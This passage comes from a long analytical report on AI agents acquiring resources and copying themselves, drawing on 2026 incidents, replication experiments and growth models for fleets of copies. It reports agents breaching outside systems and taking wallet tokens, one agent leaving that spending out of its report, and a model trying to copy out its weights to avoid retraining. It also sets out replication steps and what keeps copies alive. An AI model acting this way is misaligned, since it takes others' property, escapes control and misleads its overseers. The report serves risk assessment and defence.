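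Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, and neither had the Australian government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. The organisations with the weakest security are probably also the least likely to notice an intruder, so there may be more cases than the known ones.

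Repair was also slow after discovery in Australia. OpenAI waited about a month before it notified the agency that runs Medicare, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It e-mailed an address for public tip-offs, and staff saw the message a day and a half later. The portal stayed online until 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

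In November, the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review of the case. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that companies must tell the government immediately when a model acts out of control and must allow outside evaluation. But UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays an article in The Guardian, says only that the government will consider mandatory reporting. The official announcement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define "out of control", so it is too early to say how much sooner victims would hear of such a breach.

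### What the tests can show about ordinary use

Three of the four incidents happened in tests that told a model to break into something. All four involved agents without the usual safeguards of a public product. Some agents had impossible tasks, and OpenAI let some work for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason more. The incidents show what a model can do and that it will sometimes do it without permission, but they don't show how often a customer's agent would.

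Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The rates differ partly because AISI included failed attempts and partly because the agents had different amounts of access. Neither figure can be applied to an office assistant that sorts invoices.

The developers have some evidence that safeguards help. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it checked. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI's review of past activity covered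 billions of runs, so even several hundred incidents would be a very low rate per run.

The Medicare case is the hardest to dismiss as a product of the test, because a journalist or health economist might set such a task. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and a customer's agent might not have done the same. Still, the case shows that an agent can exceed its scope without a hostile instruction, so an operator can't rule out such behaviour just by choosing harmless tasks.

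### How much skill the extra reach required

The models in these incidents were among the most capable of their time, so the incidents do not show that weak systems are dangerous. If the five models that stayed within bounds were also less capable, AISI's results slightly support the claim that weakness protects people. But 44 runs across five models are too few to establish that, and AISI does not say why those models behaved differently.

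The skill required also varied with the barrier. Leaving OpenAI's sandbox required exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which few systems or people could have found. Once Anthropic's models were online, they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". The Morris worm, which had no ability to plan, also guessed weak passwords. A less capable model probably could not have escaped OpenAI's sandbox, but it might have managed some of the break-ins that followed from Anthropic's configuration error.

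A developer who argues that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm therefore can't rely only on how well it does against a typical defence. An agent with internet access can try thousands of systems, as Anthropic's research model did, and can get in if just one is badly protected. Its operators usually have no list of those systems and no control over their security, so the most dependable way to limit its reach is to allow connections only to named destinations.

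## Tests and incidents in which agents obtained resources

An agent that gets into someone else's computers doesn't necessarily gain resources it can use to acquire more. Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents sought data or access that would help them finish a task. Researchers have tested agents on parts of resource accumulation, usually after removing some of the obstacles. A few agents have taken money or computing power without being asked.

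### Fees from a stranger's wallet

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family. One task was to update a prototype of a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Users pay a fee to run code there, in test tokens with no market value. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI gave the model neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. The model first tried to get free tokens from developer services. When that failed, it searched 362 wallet addresses that anyone could open with public information, found one with enough tokens, and used them to pay the fees.

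The model's reasoning, quoted in Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, considered whether this was ethical, then called the funds "effectively abandoned" and the network's tokens "valueless". In its final report, the model announced that the task was complete but left out whose tokens had paid for it. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, 91 days later, when it audited earlier runs.

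Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says that the agent hid what it had done. OpenAI says only that the final response "did not disclose" the spending. The agent may have left it out as unimportant, since it had already decided that the tokens were worthless. Either way, an operator who relied on the agent's account would not have learned about the spending.

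A record of the model's deployment scope would have correctly listed a budget of zero, but that figure covered only the money that OpenAI had supplied. Similarly, a bank's cap on an agent's daily payments can't stop the agent from spending money from somebody else's account.

The case is weaker evidence that a model would take real money. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports the view that the model would have taken real ether on the main Ethereum network. But the model justified itself by the tokens' lack of value, an argument it could not have used there. It may have had few qualms about spending other people's money only because it saw no victim. An account that anyone can access is also unlikely to hold real money for long. OpenAI's main concern, that the model substituted its own estimate of harm for the owner's permission, still applies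 to more valuable property.

The model spent the tokens on its task and did not use them to gain anything further, so this is not a case of accumulation.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent called ROME got access to graphics processors meant for its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining converts computing power into money, which can pay for more computing power, so this incident is closer than the wallet incident to a loop in which an agent uses resources to gain more of them. But buying more processors with the proceeds would have been a separate step, with its own obstacles.

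### Running a shop

An agent that earns money honestly has less reason to hide than one that steals it. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, another AI company, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a mini-fridge with a tablet for payments, and the agent set prices, ordered stock and answered customers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* describes how the experiment went.

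The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful substances, but the shop made no money. The agent told some customers to pay into an account it had made up. People talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away. When demand for metal cubes surged, it set prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also ignored customers who offered far more than a drink was worth, and claimed to have discussed restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent to run such a business.

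Few of these mistakes involved difficult work. The agent lost money largely because the people it dealt with wanted discounts and it gave in. An agent has to keep the resources it obtains, even when the people it deals with want them. This difficulty provides real protection against weak agents, and tests of hacking skill don't measure it.

The experiment is a poor guide to what an agent could earn today, however. It was a single trial, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since. Some of the mistakes could also have been prevented without a better model. For instance, a harness that refused any sale below cost would have stopped the losses on metal cubes. A developer who wants to argue that a current model can't support itself would need to run a new test.

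### The parts of copying

Copying itself is the best-studied way for an agent to gain resources. The agent has to find a second computer with suitable processors, copy its weights and harness there, and start both so that the new copy responds. To last, the copy also has to stay online when people try to remove it.

In 2025, AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure these abilities one at a time. The tests cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, setting them up on new computers, and persisting there. The main result, as summarised in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

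That standard suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it can make an agent look closer to copying itself than it is. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on only 6.7 per cent of them has an even chance of at least one success in ten. With that success rate at each of four successive stages, it would get through all four about twice in 100,000 tries if it had one attempt at each stage, and about 6 per cent of the time if it had ten. Separate tests also can't capture how the stages affect one another. A careless early step may leave the agent with the wrong files or too little memory later.

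According to Air and colleagues, AISI measured an increase in replication ability from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Over about the same period, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on hour-long software tasks rising from under 5 to over 40 per cent. The similar rises suggest that replication is mostly ordinary software work. If so, a developer can't easily hold it back while making a model better at programming. AISI cautions that the abilities it tracks are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments".

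As the scores rose, Anthropic and OpenAI gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Copying with the door open

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely noticed test of the whole process, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 models with published weights, telling each agent to start a new instance of itself on a second machine, but not how to do it. An attempt succeeded only if both the model and its harness were running on the second machine and responded to a message. Eleven of the 32 managed this at least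 once in ten attempts, and the two best succeeded seven times.

The researchers' instructions included login details for a service that would provide the second machine, with a suitable processor and basic software, so the agents didn't have to break into anything, pay or prove who they were. They still had to work out which of their own files they needed and which software was missing, because the researchers had deliberately left some of it off the list.

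Pan and colleagues chose models with published weights because a commercial model's weights stay on the company's servers. An agent that copies only its harness still depends on those weights, so if the company switches the model off, both the original and the copy stop. To copy itself fully, a commercial model would first have to steal its own weights.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on similar tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues think those companies failed to bring out their models' full ability. That may partly explain the different results, but the companies' tests may also have been harder, since Pan and colleagues had simplified the step of getting a machine.

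The results on capability give some support to the view that a limited system is safe. Success rose with general ability. Its correlation with scores on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, was 0.69, and no model that averaged below 39 on LiveBench succeeded. Size predicted success less reliably. One of the two best models had 32 billion weights and the other had 123 billion, while a model with about 14 billion, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times in ten.

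Some of the 21 models that never succeeded may still be able to copy themselves. A model that succeeds in a quarter of attempts would fail ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. If an agent can keep trying, ten failures are too few to support the argument that it is safe because it cannot copy itself.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, removed the most generous of these simplifications by requiring their agents to break into the second machine before installing anything there. The target ran a website with one planted flaw and stored the login details for the whole machine where an intruder could find them. The researchers named the target in the instructions and told the agent to take it over and set up a working model on it.

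Models with published weights copied themselves. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs. The commercial models could not copy their own weights, so they installed another Qwen model that the researchers supplied. The table shows how far three generations of Claude got, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Number of runs in which the agent | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
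|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights to it | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model there | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Got the new model to respond | 2 | 6 | 29 |

The success rate for copying rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, a change far too large to be chance. The oldest of the three models could already break into this target every time, but the newer ones were better at moving a very large file and getting the software to run. GPT-5 shows the same pattern, since it logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working model. Skill at installation was therefore the limit on copying in this test, and developers train for that skill because customers pay for it.

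The break-ins were easy partly because the targets were poorly protected. Air and colleagues say that real websites rarely store such login details where an intruder can reach them, and that real organisations have firewalls and intrusion-detection software. An agent on the internet would also have to find its own targets. Few servers have processors that can run a large model, and Air and colleagues think that finding one that is both reachable and poorly protected is probably the main bottleneck, though they did not test that step.

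Refusals also affect the figures. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs in which it accepted the task (33 per cent), but it refused another 46, so its success rate over all 82 runs was 15 per cent. The rate without refusals is the right measure of what a model can do, but it overstates what a user could get the model to do on the first request. However, Air and colleagues found that describing the task as an exercise often stopped the Qwen models from refusing.

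In a further test, Air and colleagues set up four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to an agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine and copied itself there, and each copy then did the same to the next machine. The chain reached the last machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each machine had a different flaw, so a fixed routine for one would have failed on the next. But the researchers had arranged for every copy to find the next target under the same name. One completed chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as this model's first step did in the larger experiment, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

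All these agents copied themselves because researchers told them to. There is much weaker evidence that agents would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which developers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent otherwise. So a model may try to copy itself in some circumstances, but tests of ability don't measure how common those circumstances are.

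Opus 4.6 installed a different model, which could help it but might not share its goals. In these tests, the new model received the same harness and instructions, which could be enough to give it the same goal if that goal is the task in the instructions. A goal that Opus 4.6 acquired in training would not transfer, because it is in Opus 4.6's weights.

### Television boxes

The need for expensive processors is one of the better reasons to think that copies of a model can't spread far. Anthropic questioned this reason in a study published on 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The fullest account is Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. To investigate whether a model could copy its weights from one cheap, poorly secured device to another, Anthropic tested two parts of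 the process separately.

The first part is running a model on cheap hardware. Anthropic bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and spread a single 26-billion-weight model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 *tokens* a second, or about 18 words a minute, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word. In another test, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B got itself or a similar model working on eight of nine types of hardware, from hobbyists' circuit boards to data-centre processors.

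Anthropic tested the second part, spreading, on a private network of eight simulated Android devices, each left open to entry without a password. It placed an agent on one device and told it to reach the others and start a model on them. With GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other model with published weights completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The weaker models were allowed to ask a larger one for help but could not make good use of this option.

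GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices, not a copy of itself. Llama 3.1 8B has about one-ninetieth as many weights as GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout. GLM-5.2 was capable enough to spread but much too large for the devices, and the models that would fit could not spread by themselves. As long as no model that fits on household devices can spread by itself, the claim that a weak system can't copy itself across them remains correct.

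Anthropic expects the gap to close soon. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* quotes its forecast that small models (those with up to about 30 billion weights) will reach the necessary level "by the end of this year" if they improve at their historical rate. The company based this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many general benchmarks, so the forecast assumes that a small model with the right general score could also complete this particular sequence. Air and colleagues' results make that more plausible. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31. However, both models ran on a data-centre processor and attacked a machine that also had one.

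A small model can also improve without retraining. Anthropic had each instance of Qwen3.5-9B pass its notes to the next, and after five generations the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent. Agents in the Hugging Face incident benefited from one another's notes in the same way.

Critics have mostly objected to how Anthropic presented the results. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, called the work interesting engineering but not evidence of AI worms spreading in the real world. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes him, argues against using the study as a case for regulation, and says the alarming version of the results comes from joining two unconnected experiments. Meta competes with Anthropic and Townhall is a partisan outlet, but they are right on this point, because nobody has shown a model running on cheap devices and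 spreading from them.

Tom's Hardware objects that spreading this way would be slow, a problem that better models alone would not fix. At the speed of the television boxes, Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new device and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours. The hardware causes the delay. At 0.39 tokens a second, producing about 100,000 tokens takes 71 hours, while a server running at 50 tokens a second would take just over half an hour. A conventional worm can do its work in seconds if the target is as its author expected. Sending files of several gigabytes between household devices for days would also be easy to notice.

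In The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic answers that such a program would spread slowly but could work out unfamiliar devices by itself and would have no central point where people could shut it down. The company is probably right that the advantage of using a language model is adaptability. But an attacker could get much of that advantage by using ordinary code for routine steps and calling a model only when something unexpected happens.

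The success rates in these experiments are not points on one curve, because the researchers supplied different things.

| Test | What the researchers supplied | What the agent installed | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Login details and a prepared machine | Its own weights | 7 of 10 |
| Air and colleagues, published models | A named target with a planted flaw | Its own weights | 16 of 48 |
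| Air and colleagues, commercial models | A named target with a planted flaw | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 |
| Anthropic's simulated devices | Eight devices with no password | A much smaller model | All eight devices in 4 of 5 |

The published models tested after 2025 were given a harder task, so their weaker results in the last column do not show that models have become worse at copying themselves.

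### Servers that rent more servers

An agent can rent computers instead of stealing them. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a system in which each server shares freely licensed videos, holds its own Bitcoin and decides every twelve hours how to use it. A person starts the first server, and servers then rent, set up and pay for new ones through an online marketplace.

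The decisions follow fixed rules, and no language model takes part.

1. If a server has less than two days of rent left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest server it knows of and lets its lease run out.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it extends its lease.
3. If it could pay for a new server and still have about 90 days of rent in reserve, it starts one.
4. Otherwise it waits.

Suppose a server has enough money to run for 200 days. To add a new server, it pays for the new server's first 30 days and gives it 40 per cent of the money it can spare, which is worth 56 days. This would leave the original server with 114 days, so it makes the purchase. A second purchase would leave it with only about 62 days, so it doesn't make another.

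Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real program in a simulation, with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days. It then shrank as the rent ran out, and the last server expired on day 153. Buying more servers did not increase the total server time that the money paid for. At €3.27 a day, €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of one server, and the fleet ran for 3,061 server-days in total.

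With an income, the fleet held between 40 and 80 servers for most of 510 simulated days, adding 268 servers while 190 expired. But the researchers supplied this income themselves and set it at ten times the rent to make up for payments that the overloaded test network lost. They also switched it off whenever the fleet reached 60 servers, because their computer could not run many more. The simulation shows that the rules work when money is plentiful, but it doesn't test whether anyone would pay the fleet.

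Customers may not pay for storage on the fleet, which would cost €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the usual commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that people might pay more to store material that other services refuse to host, and they leave how to charge for it to later work. Every server in the prototype checks a shared code repository once a minute and runs any new code it finds, so anybody who controls the repository can control the fleet, including shutting it down.

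Under the rules, one trait, called caution, can change from parent to child. It sets how large a reserve a server keeps before it starts another. While income was coming in, less cautious servers started new ones about 50 per cent faster. When income stopped, cautious servers survived no better, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Copying could therefore favour less cautious servers without anyone intending it, at least when money is easy to come by. The evidence for this is mixed, because the most cautious servers also increased their share of the fleet.

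Such a loop needs almost no intelligence to rent and pay for servers once a person has written the program. The servers compare a few numbers and follow instructions, much as the Morris worm did. The program's developers did the rest of the work in advance, and they relied on a marketplace that sells servers to any program with Bitcoin. If every seller checked its customers' identities, the same program would fail at the first purchase, and an agent would need either a false identity or a person willing to help.

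Intelligence would be more useful for the parts this system leaves out. The system has only one supplier, and if that supplier changed its software or closed, no server could rent another. A capable agent might switch to a competitor. It might also find something to sell, which is the harder problem and the one where Project Vend's shopkeeper failed. But a server that can run a capable language model costs more to rent. A server in the simulation costs €98 a month, whereas Air and colleagues put the cost of a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month. A fleet with a model of that size on every server would have to earn roughly ten times as much to stay the same size.

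## When small gains compound

Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet of servers grew while it had money and shrank when the money ran out. Any group of copies that has to cover its own costs will do the same, because it grows only if it gains copies faster than it loses them. A system that makes two dollars a day has almost no money, but if it spends what it makes on more systems that each make two dollars a day, their total income can become large without any of them becoming more capable.

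### A simple growth model

The model here is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Each copy earns a surplus of *s* dollars a day after its running costs and spends all of it on new copies, which cost *K* dollars each. Every day, a share *m* of the copies disappears because somebody shuts them down or they fail. The number of copies then grows each day by the fraction

*g* = *s*/*K* − *m*.

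If *g* is positive, the number of copies doubles about every 0.69/*g* days. With *s* = $2 and *K* = $100, the number grows by 2 per cent a day before losses. At a loss rate of 1 per cent a day, it doubles about every 69 days, and at 3 per cent it falls. The table shows what happens to 100 copies over a year.

| Surplus per copy per day | Daily loss rate | Daily growth | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
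| $2 | 1% | 1% | 3,800 |
| $3 | 1% | 2% | 148,000 |
| $2 | 2% | 0% | 100 |
| $2 | 3% | −1% | 3 |

One extra dollar a day makes the final number almost 40 times as large. Nobody knows the inputs that precisely, so the model is no use for forecasting the size of a real fleet, but it can show what has to be true for a fleet to grow at all.

A copy breaks even when it earns enough over its lifetime to pay for one successor. At a daily loss rate of 1 per cent, a copy lasts 100 days on average and earns $200, enough for two successors. At 3 per cent, it lasts 33 days and earns $67, enough for only two-thirds of a successor.

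A small group of copies can die out by bad luck even when it would grow on average. If purchases and losses happen at random at the rates in the first row, a group that starts with one copy has a one-in-two chance of dying out, compared with about one in a thousand for a group that starts with ten copies whose luck is independent. Defenders therefore gain a lot by catching the first copy before it has made others.

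The formula also assumes that copies pool their money. If each copy has to save $100 alone, it needs 50 days, and its savings disappear if somebody shuts it down first. The group then doubles only about every 180 days, and it stops growing once the loss rate reaches about 1.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

### What growth requires

A group of copies can grow from small gains into something large if five conditions hold.

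1. *A surplus*: each copy brings in more than it costs to run.
2. *Something to buy*: the copies can turn what they gain into more copies or more capability.
3. *Slow losses*: people and accidents remove copies more slowly than the group adds them.
4. *Room to grow*: gains don't dry up as the number of copies rises.
5. *A shared aim*: new copies pursue the same goal as the old ones.

The list omits skill because skill matters only through its effect on the conditions. A limit on skill prevents growth if it keeps every copy from covering its costs. But once copies can cover their costs and replace themselves, limiting each copy's skill doesn't limit the group's total. In the table's first row, the group's surplus rises from $200 a day to about $7,700, although no copy has improved.

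Running many copies of an AI system increases harm most when the work divides into many small pieces, such as sending fraudulent messages. If one copy can't find a new software flaw, though, 10,000 copies may not find it either, because they tend to overlook the same things.

### Earning more than it costs to run

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system could support itself without a human operator. In the paper's "economic loop", the agent sells work online and uses the income to keep itself running. It breaks even when its expected revenue covers the costs of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

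Failed attempts can be the largest of these costs. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, on which leading agents completed 2.5 per cent of the work from start to finish. At that rate, an agent pays for 40 attempts to collect one fee. If an attempt costs $5, the agent must charge more than $200 per project to break even. The test dates from 2025, and newer agents probably do better.

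There is little evidence of real earnings. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim on LinkedIn that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. If the blogging agent had run all week at that price, it would have cost $168, leaving a surplus of about $4.60 a day. That is more than the $2 in the growth model, but the earnings figure comes from one person's account of a single week.

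Agents can also run at a loss when profitable work is available. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put GPT and DeepSeek agents into 12 simulated worlds, six in each, where they earned "energy" by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each agent started with 38 units, paid 3 a day plus a small charge for every call to its model, and dropped out when it had nothing left. Together, the agents earned 944 units and were charged about 3,840, so they ran mostly on energy the researchers had given them. The three puzzles offered each day were worth 70 units, more than twice the daily cost of running six agents. The researchers set these rewards and charges, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent could earn on the real internet.

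Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. That is true of a single agent, but a growing group would soon saturate a narrow market.

An agent that takes over other people's computers doesn't have to rent its own. *Import AI 467*, an issue of Clark's newsletter (2026), describes a prototype by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere that runs its model on the processors of the computers it has broken into. For a program like this, *s*/*K* is the number of new machines each copy captures per day, and the rest of the growth model stays the same.

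Rent may rise for the agents that do pay it. Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects smarter AI to make computing power more expensive. If an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, Patel argues, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. Companies with legitimate uses for the processors would bid up the rent, and an agent without an operator would have to pay the higher rent too.

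A small increase in rent would eliminate a small surplus. If a copy earns $26 a day and pays $24 to rent its machine, a rent increase of just over 8 per cent would use up the remaining $2.

### Turning money into copies

Qu and colleagues' second loop is replication, in which an agent rents another machine and installs a copy of itself there. Until it can do this, the agent depends on a particular machine or account, and whoever controls that can stop it, however much money it has.

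Identity checks make this step harder. An agent has no legal identity, so it would struggle to open a bank account, and Qu and colleagues expect it to depend on sellers that accept cryptocurrency. In the growth model, an identity check that costs $100 to get past raises *K*, the cost of a new copy, from $100 to $200. *s*/*K* then falls to 1 per cent, so a loss rate of 1 per cent is enough to stop growth. If 50 copies can share one identity, the check adds only $2 to the cost of each, though the seller could then remove all 50 by closing one account.

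Checks by cloud providers and governments can make a line of self-copying agents die out without stopping every purchase. If each copy makes fewer than one successor on average, the line eventually ends, although someone can always start a new one. Qu and colleagues therefore understate what checks can do when they argue that such control affects how common these agents become, not whether they exist. The checks must cover enough sellers, though, because agents will go wherever copying is cheapest.

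How copies hold their money also affects how easily people can stop them. Qu and colleagues describe groups in which each copy keeps its own earnings, groups that share one wallet with their developer, and groups that mix the two, with each copy passing on part of its surplus. They expect the shared and mixed arrangements to appear first, because these let the developer profit. A shared wallet also makes it easier to save for new copies. But the developer can halt growth by emptying it, and a court might be able to order the developer to do so.

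Money can buy capability as well as copies. Patel's figures imply that renting an H100 costs about $1.90 an hour. At that price, the $7,700 a day in the earlier example would rent nearly 170 of them, enough to run a much larger model than any single copy could afford. If the larger model earns more, the surplus grows, and growth speeds up.

A similar loop already operates at AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but found that human researchers still control the process. An agent acting alone would need the company's data, processors and expertise to run such a loop.

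### How quickly people remove copies

The replication experiments didn't measure a loss rate, because nobody in them tried to remove the copies. AISI did test whether agents could keep access to computers. The best models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example through providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and stay there. Newer models have since become much better at copying themselves, but that is little evidence of how long a copy would last.

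The best available figures come from Mirai, a program that took over household devices in 2016. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, and 74 per cent when customers received no notice. If infections disappeared at a steady rate, the losses were about 17 and 9 per cent a day, far above the 2 per cent that would stop growth in the first example.

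But programs that capture devices can spread much faster than 2 per cent a day. If each copy makes one new copy in a given time, the group grows if more than half of the copies survive that long. At the Mirai rates, half of the copies would be gone after 3.8 days with quarantine and after 7.2 days without notice. The table compares these limits with Anthropic's estimates of how long two small models would need to set themselves up on a television box.

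| Model | Time to make a copy | With quarantine | Without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights | 1.2 to 2.1 days | Grows | Grows |
| 26 billion weights | 3.0 to 6.3 days | Grows only if copying takes less than 3.8 days | Grows |

The table assumes that every attempt succeeds and that finding a new device takes no time, which is far too generous. If only one attempt in three succeeded, the smaller model would need 3.5 to 6.4 days per copy, and quarantine would stop it at most values in that range. Anthropic has not shown that either model can complete the whole sequence by itself.

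Mirai may also be a poor guide to how quickly people would remove such a program. It stayed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. A program that saved its weights on the device could survive a restart, but the program's large file transfers would make it easier to notice.

Loss rates also change as a group grows. A handful of copies may attract no attention, but security companies will look for 100,000. Copies that share a weakness can all disappear at once, so a group that has grown steadily for a year may collapse in a day.

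Copies can lower their losses by helping one another. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, agents about to run out of energy received 34 transfers from others, and in 30 of those cases the recipient was still running after the next daily charge.

### Running out of room

Palisade, Air and colleagues' organisation, measured how long copying takes and how often it succeeds, and published a simulator that extrapolates from those results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, a version of Claude Opus reached 13,000 copies in 12 hours in the simulator, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Starting from one copy, that means doubling about every 53 minutes. At the same pace, there would be about 170 million copies after a day, surely far more than the number of poorly protected servers that can run a large model.

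Growth normally slows before a group reaches such a limit. A common way to model this is to reduce the gains in proportion to the room already used:

*g* = (*s*/*K*)(1 − *N*/*L*) − *m*.

Here *N* is the number of copies and *L* is the number at which gains fall to zero. The group stops growing at *N* = *L*(1 − *mK*/*s*). With gains of 2 per cent, losses of 1 per cent and a limit of 10,000, the group levels off at 5,000 copies. Halving the limit, for instance by securing half of the vulnerable machines, halves the final number, and raising the loss rate to 2 per cent reduces the final number to zero.

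The limit on growth depends on how the copies get their resources. Copies that write blog posts compete for the same readers, so the second thousand will earn less than the first. Copies that capture household devices can expand further. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the Kimwolf network hijacked more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes.

The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks such a network could keep growing even if it spread more slowly than some conventional malware, provided that infected devices infect enough others.

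### Many copies, little computing power

Even a large number of copies can have little combined computing power. Anthropic estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined power of at most about 40 H100s, according to the Czech website Centrum.cz. Two million devices would provide about 15 per copy, the same number of television boxes that Anthropic needed to run one 26-billion-weight model.

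Renting 40 H100s at $1.90 an hour each would cost about $1,800 a day. Together they have 3,200 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most three copies of GLM-5.2, the only model with published weights that completed Anthropic's copying test unaided. Someone who heard only that 133,000 copies were at large would greatly overestimate their computing power.

How much the lack of computing power matters depends on the task. At the television boxes' speed, one copy would take about eight and a half minutes to write a 200-token message, but the whole fleet could write about 22 million of them a day. A plan that requires a long sequence of reasoning would take days, and adding copies would not speed it up. A fleet like this is therefore better suited to mass fraud than to designing a stronger AI system. It would also have connections in many homes, which the comparison with H100s leaves out.

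A few hundred copies in data centres could have more computing power than the whole household fleet. In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, the Anthropic researchers call the slow version a "digital slime mold", but they also mention a model that breaks into data centres at high speed and one that cheats people out of computing credits. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

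### Whether copies keep the same aim

An exact copy of a model, with the same instructions and memory, starts with the same goal, but later changes can alter that goal. Qu and colleagues' third loop is adaptation, in which an agent rewrites its strategies, tools or code as conditions change. Their analysis assumes that the agent's top-level goal stays fixed, and they say it is poorly understood what would happen if the goal changed.

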